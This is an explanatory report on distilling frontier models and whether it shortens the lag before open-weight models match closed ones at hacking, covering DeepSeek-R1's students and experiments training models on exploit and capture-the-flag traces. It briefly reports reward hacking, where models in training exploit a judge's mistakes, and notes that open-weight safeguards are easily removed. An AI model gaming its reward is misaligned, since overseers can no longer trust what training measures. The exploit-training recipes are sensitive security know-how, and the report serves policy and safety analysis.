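# Distillation from frontier models and the cyber lag of open-weight AI

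## Distillation, open weights and the cyber lag

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Since 2025 it has also caused disputes between companies, with OpenAI and Anthropic accusing Chinese competitors of training on the outputs of American models without permission. Many of the Chinese models are free for anyone to download, and the best models, wherever they are made, are now skilled at breaking into computer systems. The dispute is therefore partly about security, and it raises the question of whether distillation, together with training on coding tasks that a computer can check, shortens the time before a freely downloadable model can match the hacking skill of the best commercial ones.

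### Open and closed models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters, plus a fairly small program that uses them to compute text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers' software sends requests through an interface, the API, and gets text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and from then on anyone can download, run and modify them. (The training data and the training code may well stay secret.)

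Since 2023, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skill of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. The top performers in its tests have always been closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also describes benefits of open weights. An open-weight model can run privately, without sending data back to its maker, and the maker cannot change or switch off a model that a business depends on. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

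Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards, or take the model offline. These measures all depend on controlling access, which the developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights, since copies spread to machines that nobody monitors. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can often undo it easily. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open-weight models.

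### Two forms of distillation

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score, the logit $z_i$, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with image and speech classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

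$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution. If a teacher gives one option 99% and the only other option 1%, then at $T=2$ the split becomes roughly 91% to 9%, so the unlikely option has more influence on a student trained to copy the teacher.

Why would anyone want the unlikely options? Because they carry much of what the teacher knows. In the paper's own example, a classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A label that just reads "BMW" contains none of this. So the student learns to match the whole distribution, and the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities $q$ and the student's $p$, both at temperature $T$:

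$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = T^2 \sum_i q_i^{(T)} \log \frac{q_i^{(T)}}{p_i^{(T)}}$$

The sum is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients, which shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the divergence only by a term that the student cannot affect. Developers usually add a second loss term for the correct answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.5 to 0.9 as the typical weight on the divergence.

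Distillation can greatly reduce a small network's errors. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the big one's soft probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, the student saw no 3s during distillation. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after one number, its built-in bias against that digit, was corrected. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

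All of this needs the teacher's probabilities, and the customer of a closed model normally gets only text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation under exactly this restriction, names GPT-5 and Claude as models whose logits are out of reach. The method that remains goes back to machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences. There are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so they let the teacher write one output $\hat{y}$ for each input $x$ and trained the student to make that output likely:

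$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is everything before it. The approximation is crude, since a single output held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability in Kim and Rush's German experiments, but their best student lost little quality while running ten times faster than the teacher. They chose $\hat{y}$ by searching for an output to which the teacher assigned high probability. A buyer of API access instead gets a random sample from the teacher, a variant that the paper mentions in a footnote.

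*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a student model sees only the sampled token, its target puts all the probability on that token, and the divergence reduces to the log-likelihood loss above. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, uses the same loss. Distilling through an API is therefore ordinary SFT on examples written by another model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this use of "distillation" an abuse of terminology, since the original meaning required the full distribution. The wider meaning is now the usual one, though, and the accusations against Chinese developers use it.

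Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed accusation of unauthorised distillation, describes distillation as a legitimate method that frontier developers routinely apply to their own models. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaches the provider's terms, which for most commercial APIs forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. The accusers call such a breach a "distillation attack".

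### Reasoning traces and checkable rewards

Current models usually write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step working-out, before the final answer. A student can learn more from the trace than from the answer alone. For a hard programming problem, the trace also shows which approaches the teacher tried and why it dropped some of them. Closed developers therefore hide their traces or replace them with summaries, but summaries may not be enough to prevent distillation. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained students on the summaries that commercial frontier models show, and the students still gained a fair amount of skill at mathematics.

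The other half of the recipe needs no teacher model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on tasks where a program can check the answer. A correct answer gets a fixed reward, and any other answer gets 0.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and there are two tests: the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 4, 1, 3, 2 should give 2.5. The model's first program sorts the list and returns the middle element. It passes the first test but fails the second, because a list of four has no middle element, so it gets a reward of 0. Another attempt averages the two central elements when the length is even. It passes both tests and gets a reward of 1. Training then makes programs like the second more likely, without anyone having to identify the faulty line or write a correct solution.

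In practice the model makes many attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 4 attempts out of 16 pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the passing programs score 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This weakness of RLVR explains why a teacher is so useful. Even when the student never solves a problem, a teacher's worked solution gives it something to imitate at every token.

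Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of SFT and RLVR separately in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They first used SFT to train a small Nvidia model to imitate 1.2 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight teacher. Then they applied RLVR with a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. On the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, the model's score rose from 130 out of 600 to 280 after SFT and to 291 after RLVR. RLVR without the teacher's traces raised the score only from 130 to about 149.

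Those numbers don't establish a general ratio. The reinforcement stage ran for only a few dozen steps on fewer than 3,000 problems. A much larger Nvidia model, which started at 45.5%, gained only about five points from a smaller set of the same teacher's traces, and Ficek and colleagues attribute the difference to its stronger start. The developers accused in the dispute already have strong models, so they could gain much less from a teacher than a weak student would.

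*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the teacher's ability as a ceiling on distillation from text, but adding RLVR can take a student past its teacher, at least on narrow tasks whose answers can be checked. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model of 14 billion parameters on the answers of DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion. After that stage the student scored about 63% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, compared with the teacher's 73.3%. Several rounds of reinforcement learning raised the student's score to 74.6%.

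A teacher can also help with the reinforcement stage. This stage needs thousands of problems with reliable tests, and a strong model can write them. It can also grade answers that no program can check, by scoring them against a list of criteria. Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories used Claude both to generate tasks and to grade answers, and bases this on traffic patterns from accounts it attributes to them. In either case, Claude's judgement shapes what the student learns, even though the student may never imitate Claude's text. A teacher is not strictly necessary here either, since van Duijn and colleagues describe a system in which a model's own coding and test-writing abilities improve each other.

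Imitating a teacher model works least well for the hardest hacking tasks. A student trained only on the teacher's steps must continue from its own steps once in use, and its mistakes lead it into situations that the teacher's text never covered. van Duijn and colleagues note that this mismatch compounds over long sequences of actions, and an attack on a network is such a sequence. One remedy is to have the teacher score the student's own actions, but this requires continuing access to the teacher, while plain SFT needs only stored text.

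### The cyber lag

The cyber lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of hacking skill and an open-weight model reaching the same level. To measure it, one gives both kinds of model the same test, finds the earliest closed model that scored about as well as the open-weight one, and subtracts the release dates:

$$\text{lag}(s) = \text{date}_{\text{open}}(s) - \text{date}_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

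where each date is the release of the first model of its kind to reach score $s$. AISI put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has it at six to seven months in October.

The measured lag is less certain than subtracting release dates suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks of general ability, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The analysis also dates each gap to the moment an open model closes it, so Kimi K2.5 is assigned one gap of about ten months although the model itself was nearer the frontier than that. Release dates also don't show when a skill first existed. If a frontier company holds back a finished model for three months, the measured lag is three months shorter without any progress in open models.

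Defenders want the lag to be long because they can use the closed model first. AISI calls this preparation time, when those with access to the best closed systems can look for holes in their own software and close them before attackers get an equally capable model that nobody can monitor or ban them from using. Even a finished fix takes time to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. A long lag also hurts some defenders, who cannot send their code to an outside company and so depend on open-weight models.

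### The causal chain

For distillation to shorten the cyber lag, four things have to hold in turn.

1. The developer of an open-weight model has access to a stronger closed model, in enough volume to train on.
2. Training on that model's outputs transfers skill at coding and reasoning, beyond what the developer would have reached alone in the same time.
3. The skill carries over to security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it.
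4. The developer releases the weights, and no safeguard that travels with them holds.

Anthropic asserts most of this chain, and adds that models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's protections. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its account needs independent support. The fourth condition is the least controversial, but it has little to do with distillation, because an open-weight model cannot be recalled whether or not its developer distilled from a closed model.

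Independent opinion is most cautious on the second point, whether distillation explains the short lag. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that training on a frontier model's outputs could reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold. It doubts that this saving covers the roughly tenfold gap in computing power between the leading companies and the rest, and expects that anyone who wants a strong reasoning model must still run their own large-scale reinforcement learning. Developers also catch up by reading papers, hiring from one another and inventing their own methods, so a short lag doesn't prove that distillation caused it. Proving that would require knowing how long the lag would have been if the same developers had had no closed model to distill from, which nobody has been able to observe.

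## DeepSeek-R1 and the models trained on its answers

The best public evidence on the second of those conditions, that training on a stronger model's outputs transfers skill, comes from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that anyone may copy. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 and described its training in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version, appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on R1's answers. For comparison, it trained another model, the same size as one of the six, without a teacher model.

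### R1-Zero and GRPO

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek denies adding any on purpose. DeepSeek skipped the usual first step of fine-tuning on worked examples, trained the model directly using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and called the result R1-Zero. One reward was for correct answers, which a program checked by comparing maths answers with the known ones and running competition code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning and the final answer in their proper places. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning tasks, because in long training runs a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

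The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, 16 in this case, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

This is the comparison with the group's average described earlier, measured in standard deviations. In that example, 4 of 16 programs passed and the mean reward was 0.25. (If all 16 have the right format, the format reward is the same for each and cancels out.) The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so each passing program gets $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each failing one $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one program passes, the mean falls to 0.0625 and the standard deviation to 0.242, and the passing program gets 3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore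 gives a single success more than twice the weight that each success has when four programs pass.

Training adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

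Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer to question $q$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated it and $\pi_\theta$ is the current model. The two models differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and then updated the model in 16 batches. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the rest become less probable. The clip removes the incentive to keep raising a good answer's probability beyond a set ratio, and the last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek updated every 400 steps. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how promising each partial answer is. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead.

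R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its answers grew much longer, though the model was not rewarded for length. As it learned to go back over its work, it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. The method seems to need a large model, since DeepSeek had first tried it on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and neither improved meaningfully on AIME.

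### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore prepared a few thousand "cold-start" examples to give the model a starting point before reinforcement learning. It sampled several solutions per problem from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and the annotators checked the results. The original tests for about 7,700 competition programming problems were not public, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote new ones. DeepSeek threw out tests that known correct programs failed and favoured those that caught known faulty programs.

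SFT on the cold-start examples made the model much worse at maths, and the first reinforcement stage recovered most of the loss. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to produce the dataset that all the later students depend on. The model wrote several answers to each problem in a large set, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. That gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. Another 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and some software engineering. The whole set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens.

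DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on this set, so R1 is itself distilled from an earlier version of R1. Training ended with a second stage of reinforcement learning, which lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used rewards for general helpfulness and harmlessness, which come from neural reward models, only in the last 400 steps because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
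|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| After cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 57.5 | 39.6 |
| After first reinforcement stage | 74.0 | 63.5 | 44.6 |
| After SFT on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 45.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 49.2 |

R1 gained little on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs from real software projects. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, already scored 42.0. DeepSeek says this is because such tasks take a long time to check, so it had not yet applied large-scale reinforcement learning to them. R1 is therefore good evidence about short problems with quick tests, but weaker evidence about the long tasks that hacking resembles.

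Once the teacher model existed, a dataset carrying much of its skill cost very little to make. Excluding the base model, DeepSeek counts 147,000 GPU hours, of which 5,000 went to creating the SFT data. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $10,000 out of $294,000.

### The students and the model without a teacher

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the same 800,000 samples, using only SFT. It also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without SFT, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems.

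| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | distillation | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | distillation | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | distillation | 50.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | distillation | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | distillation | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | distillation | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B | reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 40.2 |

The 32B model scored 25.6 points higher in maths and 17 points higher in coding when it learned from a teacher than when it was trained by reinforcement learning. This measures how much a developer gains when someone else has already trained the teacher, which is what the accusations against Chinese companies are about. It doesn't show that imitation beats reinforcement learning for the same total computation, because the student's lead depends on the computation DeepSeek had already used to train a teacher about twenty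 times as large.

We also can't tell from one training run without a teacher how far reinforcement learning could take a 32B model. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran et al., 2025) reports LiveCodeBench scores of 61.3 for QwQ-32B, a later Qwen model trained partly with reinforcement learning, and 58.1 for R1's 32B student. A smaller experiment by DeepSeek supports the same conclusion as the large one. DeepSeek started with a 7B maths model from August 2024, before the first public reasoning model, to be sure that the base had seen no reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning alone took this model to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version and 55.5% for R1's 7B student, which had a newer base.

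DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### The cascade

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, and announced that customers could also use its API outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. Other groups soon trained models on R1's outputs, and some of those models were then used to train others, forming a chain known as a distillation cascade.

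Developers also trained on answers from models other than R1. The Sky-T1 project had already used QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used traces from Google's closed Gemini model. The OpenThoughts project (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) began with R1 as the teacher and later switched to QwQ-32B. The last row of the table shows the Nvidia experiment by Ficek and colleagues on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

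| Student | Teacher | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 43.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 63.3 |
| s1 32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 50.0 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | QwQ-32B | 1,200,000 | LiveCodeBench 51.7 (R1's 7B student: 34.5) |
| OpenCodeReasoning 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 736,712 | LiveCodeBench 61.8 (R1's 32B student: 58.1) |
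| Small Nvidia model (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,200,000 | IOI 2025 from 130 to 280 out of 600 |

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos used the same number of examples, and the one with the stronger teacher scored 20 points higher. But a model with higher scores is not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, mostly with 31,600 examples each, and found that students learned more from QwQ-32B than from R1. This was despite R1 scoring 9 points higher than QwQ-32B on one coding test and 23 points higher on a science test. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) covers 55 pairings of teacher and student on the same 5,000 maths problems, with results that varied widely between pairs. Developers may therefore do better with a suitable open-weight teacher than with the strongest closed one.

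How much data a student needs depends on the subject, and maths needs little. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 1,000 selected examples in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and using their whole pool of 59,000 brought no substantial gain. Choosing the 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered AIME scores by about 30 points on average. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reports that a selection of the attempts left over from a teacher's own reinforcement learning taught maths about as well as a random set with 21 times as many problems.

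Coding takes far more training examples than maths. Bespoke-Stratos 32B, which was strong on AIME after 17,000 examples, scored only 30.1 on LiveCodeBench in tests by Ahmad and colleagues. Their own student models kept improving as the dataset grew from 25,000 to 736,712 samples, with no sign of levelling off. A thousand exchanges with a closed model might therefore noticeably improve a student model's maths but would probably improve its programming much less, which matters when judging accusations of unauthorised distillation.

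The teacher's answers don't have to be correct for a student to learn from them. Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set were correct, and none of the methods Guha and colleagues tried for filtering out bad answers clearly helped. Ahmad and colleagues trained one student on 151,251 programs that passed their tests and another on the same number that failed. The student trained on failed programs scored higher, 52.3 to 47.0, probably because those programs came from harder problems. The reasoning in them was evidently still worth imitating.

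By 2026 the cascades had spread from contest problems to longer tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) extends the OpenThoughts work to agents, models that use tools over many steps. The training set of *Feyospace-v1* (2026) has 164,269 traces, 136,092 of them from security and hardware tasks. It is smaller than Nvidia's set of 1.2 million traces, but it directly targets the skills used to measure the cyber lag. The students are three Qwen models of 27 to 122 billion parameters, and the teachers include the open-weight models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Kimi K2.7.

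### Does the student copy style or ability?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) gave good reason to doubt that training on a stronger model's answers would work. It found that imitating ChatGPT improved open models' style and made them better at following instructions, but that they still fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing the difference. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a strong base model, which imitators of its outputs would lack.

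Writing style can't explain the scores of the models trained on R1's answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so fluent writing doesn't affect whether it is correct. Nor does it help a program pass tests. So the broad version of the objection, that imitation doesn't improve problem solving, no longer holds.

One difference from earlier imitations of ChatGPT is that models trained on R1's answers learn from its full reasoning as well as its finished replies. Allouah and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a Llama model of 3 billion parameters on reasoning traces from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored under 1% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces. The very low starting score suggests that much of the gain came from learning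 to write out its working at all, rather than from a transfer of skill. On the harder MATH problems, the model scored 11.3% after training on answers alone and only 12% to 16% after training on traces.

The students also have better base models than in 2023, and the old paper holds up well on this point. Training on a teacher's answers can't make up for everything that a small base model lacks. After training on the same 800,000 samples, a 1.5B model scored 28.9% on AIME and a 32B model scored 72.6%. The 1.5B student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in maths (28.9 to 9.3) but did much worse in coding (16.9 to 32.9).

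A newer form of the objection is that distillation mostly brings out ability the base model already has. s1 is strong evidence for this, because a thousand examples raised the score by 23 points and can hardly contain much new mathematics. The usefulness of wrong answers also fits. The coding results fit less well, because the gains continued into the hundreds of thousands of examples and depended on what the examples covered. When Ahmad and colleagues added 356,000 C++ samples, their 32B student's score on olympiad problems that require C++ rose from 145.5 to 175.5, while its Python scores barely moved. I think distillation probably both brings out existing ability and adds new ability, but neither experiment can separate the two effects.

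The difference matters for the cyber lag because the developer may have had no other quick way to get a skill that its base model lacked. If the skill was already latent in the base model, the developer could have brought it out with its own reinforcement learning, and distilling from the teacher saved time and computing power.

The failure described in 2023 still occurs in some cases. According to *Feyospace-v1*, small students learn reliably from detailed traces, but when a trace skips intermediate steps, they imitate its short form without learning the computation behind it. Imitation also works least well on the hardest problems. The 32B student of Ahmad and colleagues nearly equalled R1 on LiveCodeBench's easy problems (98.2 against R1's 98.5) but trailed it on the hard ones (31.5 against 37.4).

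### Reinforcement learning after distillation

DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its students, but noted that doing so could help them substantially. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia researchers applied it to R1's 7B student and raised its score by 14.5 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 on AIME 2025. They trained the model on maths problems first and then on code. The maths stage gave the code stage a much better starting point and led to a higher final score on LiveCodeBench, so some of what the model learned from maths carried over to code. Nvidia's follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), covers how SFT and reinforcement learning work together.

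*Seed-Coder* (2025) reports a similar result for programming. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.0 on LiveCodeBench after a modest amount of distillation from R1, and 53.6 after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's own 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 51.9. The Seed-Coder developers limited the distillation because too much of it changes the base model and may hide what that model could do by itself.

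These gains contrast with DeepSeek's own attempts at pure reinforcement learning on small models, which had mostly failed. The training compares answers within a group, and a weak model produces too many groups in which every answer is wrong. A model already trained on R1's answers solves enough problems for the comparison to be useful. Distillation and reinforcement learning are therefore hard to separate as causes of a short lag, since a few thousand traces from another model can make a developer's own reinforcement learning much more productive.

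### Why a cascade is hard to control

A closed provider's bans, hidden traces and terms of use affect only people who need its API. Muennighoff and colleagues needed Gemini's API to get the traces for s1. Ahmad and colleagues needed no closed API, because R1 wrote all their solutions and open-weight Llama and Qwen models checked the questions for overlap with the tests. Guha and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate the difficulty of coding questions, but open-weight models wrote the reasoning that the student models imitated.

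If an open-weight model has learned from a closed model, with or without permission, it can pass on what it learned to any model trained on its answers. The developers of those later models never agreed to the closed provider's terms and have no account that the provider could ban. API restrictions can slow the training of the first open-weight model, but they can't stop others from learning from it once its weights are public.

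A cascade mainly reduces the size of model that a given skill requires. In January 2025 R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 65.9 on LiveCodeBench. By April a 32B student had reached 61.8, and before the end of the year Nvidia's 14B student, also trained with reinforcement learning, had overtaken an updated R1 on a newer version of the test. Smaller models are cheaper to run and need less specialised hardware, so more people can use them, including attackers. But a cascade doesn't by itself bring open-weight models closer to the closed frontier. The cyber lag depends on the best open-weight model, and students that only imitate an open teacher usually end up somewhat below it.

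R1's scores are now far behind those of the strongest models. Problems like those in AIME 2024 no longer separate these models from one another, and *Feyospace-v1* places the open-weight models it used as teachers at roughly the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. R1's training method has stayed relevant for longer. An outside researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that the model had been "quite influential", particularly on reinforcement learning research in 2025. Developers who caught up after January 2025 could therefore use both R1's answers and its published training method.

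## Experiments on whether coding skill carries over to security tasks

R1's students learned from answers about maths, science and contest programming. For distillation to shorten the cyber lag, training on a teacher's answers must also make a model better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is the third of the four conditions. A developer can train a student directly on a teacher's attempts at security tasks, or train it on ordinary coding and reasoning answers, which may improve its security skills by making it a better programmer.

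Several published experiments show that the direct method works, at least on short exercises. The evidence on the indirect method matters more for the dispute, but it is thinner and partly contradictory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the campaigns against Claude as aimed largely at coding, data analysis, tool use and logical reasoning.

### Training on security traces

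Each training example in these experiments is a record of an agent's reasoning, the commands it issued and the output it got back. A program usually checks whether each attempt succeeded, and the researchers discard the failures.

The newest experiment, *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), has the smallest student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Mayoral-Vilches trained it by on-policy distillation, in which the teacher, here a larger open-weight model, scores the student's own output instead of supplying finished text. The student was tested on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in which the solver must recover a hidden string. On an existing version that divides the challenges into 171 smaller tasks, its score rose from 7.6% to 21.1%. Every model had only five steps and one attempt per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.2% under these limits, far below the open-weight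 Mistral Large 4 at 54.4%, so the test is a poor guide to how close the student came to the frontier. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company that makes the model.

*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of this question because one of its teachers was a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers planted flaws in real C and C++ projects. They kept a flaw only if the project still passed its own tests and a demonstration input triggered the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 met both conditions. The teacher then worked on tasks made from these flaws, and 1,194 of its successful traces became training data for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

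The main test was SEC-bench, where a model has to repair 150 known vulnerabilities from 24 projects. Gemma scored 58.0% before training and 72.7% afterwards, and the teacher scored 74.0%. The gain is 14.7 points. The share of the gap to the closed model that the student closed is

$$\frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{closed}} - s_{\text{before}}} = \frac{72.7 - 58.0}{74.0 - 58.0} = \frac{14.7}{16.0} \approx 92\%$$

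The student went from 87 repairs to 109 out of 150 tasks, and the teacher made 111. With so few tasks, the student's final score of 72.7% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Even if the other two scores were exact, the student could have closed anywhere from about half of its gap with the teacher to more than all of it. The teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, is also a small, cheap model, so a student that catches up with it may still be far behind the best closed models.

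*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest student, OpenAegis, a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters trained with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 as its teacher. The test, CyberGym, covers 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 projects. A model gets the code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. With an hour for each task, the Qwen model solved 29.6% before this training and 58.1% after. The paper does not compare it with any closed model. The training and test tasks both come from published vulnerabilities in open-source software, and the methods section describes no check for overlap, so part of the gain may come from code the model saw in training.

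The two older experiments come from one team at Amazon, and both started from the same open-weight model, Qwen3-32B. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had no working CTF challenges to train on, because organisers usually take them offline after a competition, so they used 6,188 write-ups in which human competitors explained their solutions. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played a competitor who had not seen the write-up. A second copy, which could read the write-up, simulated the computer's output for each command and gave small hints when the first got stuck. Training Qwen3-32B on 9,464 traces of these simulated sessions raised its score on real challenges across three benchmarks from 22.0% to 33.4%, compared with 37.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

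The same team then built real environments for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), setting up 658 working challenges from a public teaching archive. Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 were the teachers. The student was trained on only 486 traces, all from attempts that had recovered the hidden string. It solved 103 of the 323 test challenges (31.9%), compared with 108 for the Cyber-Zero student, which was trained on about twenty times as much data.

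| Student | Teacher | Traces | Test | Before | After | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias3-micro, 4B (October 2026) | larger open-weight model | — | Cybench, 171 subtasks | 7.6 | 21.1 | Claude Opus 5.5: 29.2 |
| CyberForge, 31B (August 2026) | GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 1,194 | SEC-bench, 150 repairs | 58.0 | 72.7 | GPT-5.4-mini: 74.0 |
| OpenAegis, 397B (August 2026) | GLM-5.2 | — | CyberGym | 29.6 | 58.1 | — |
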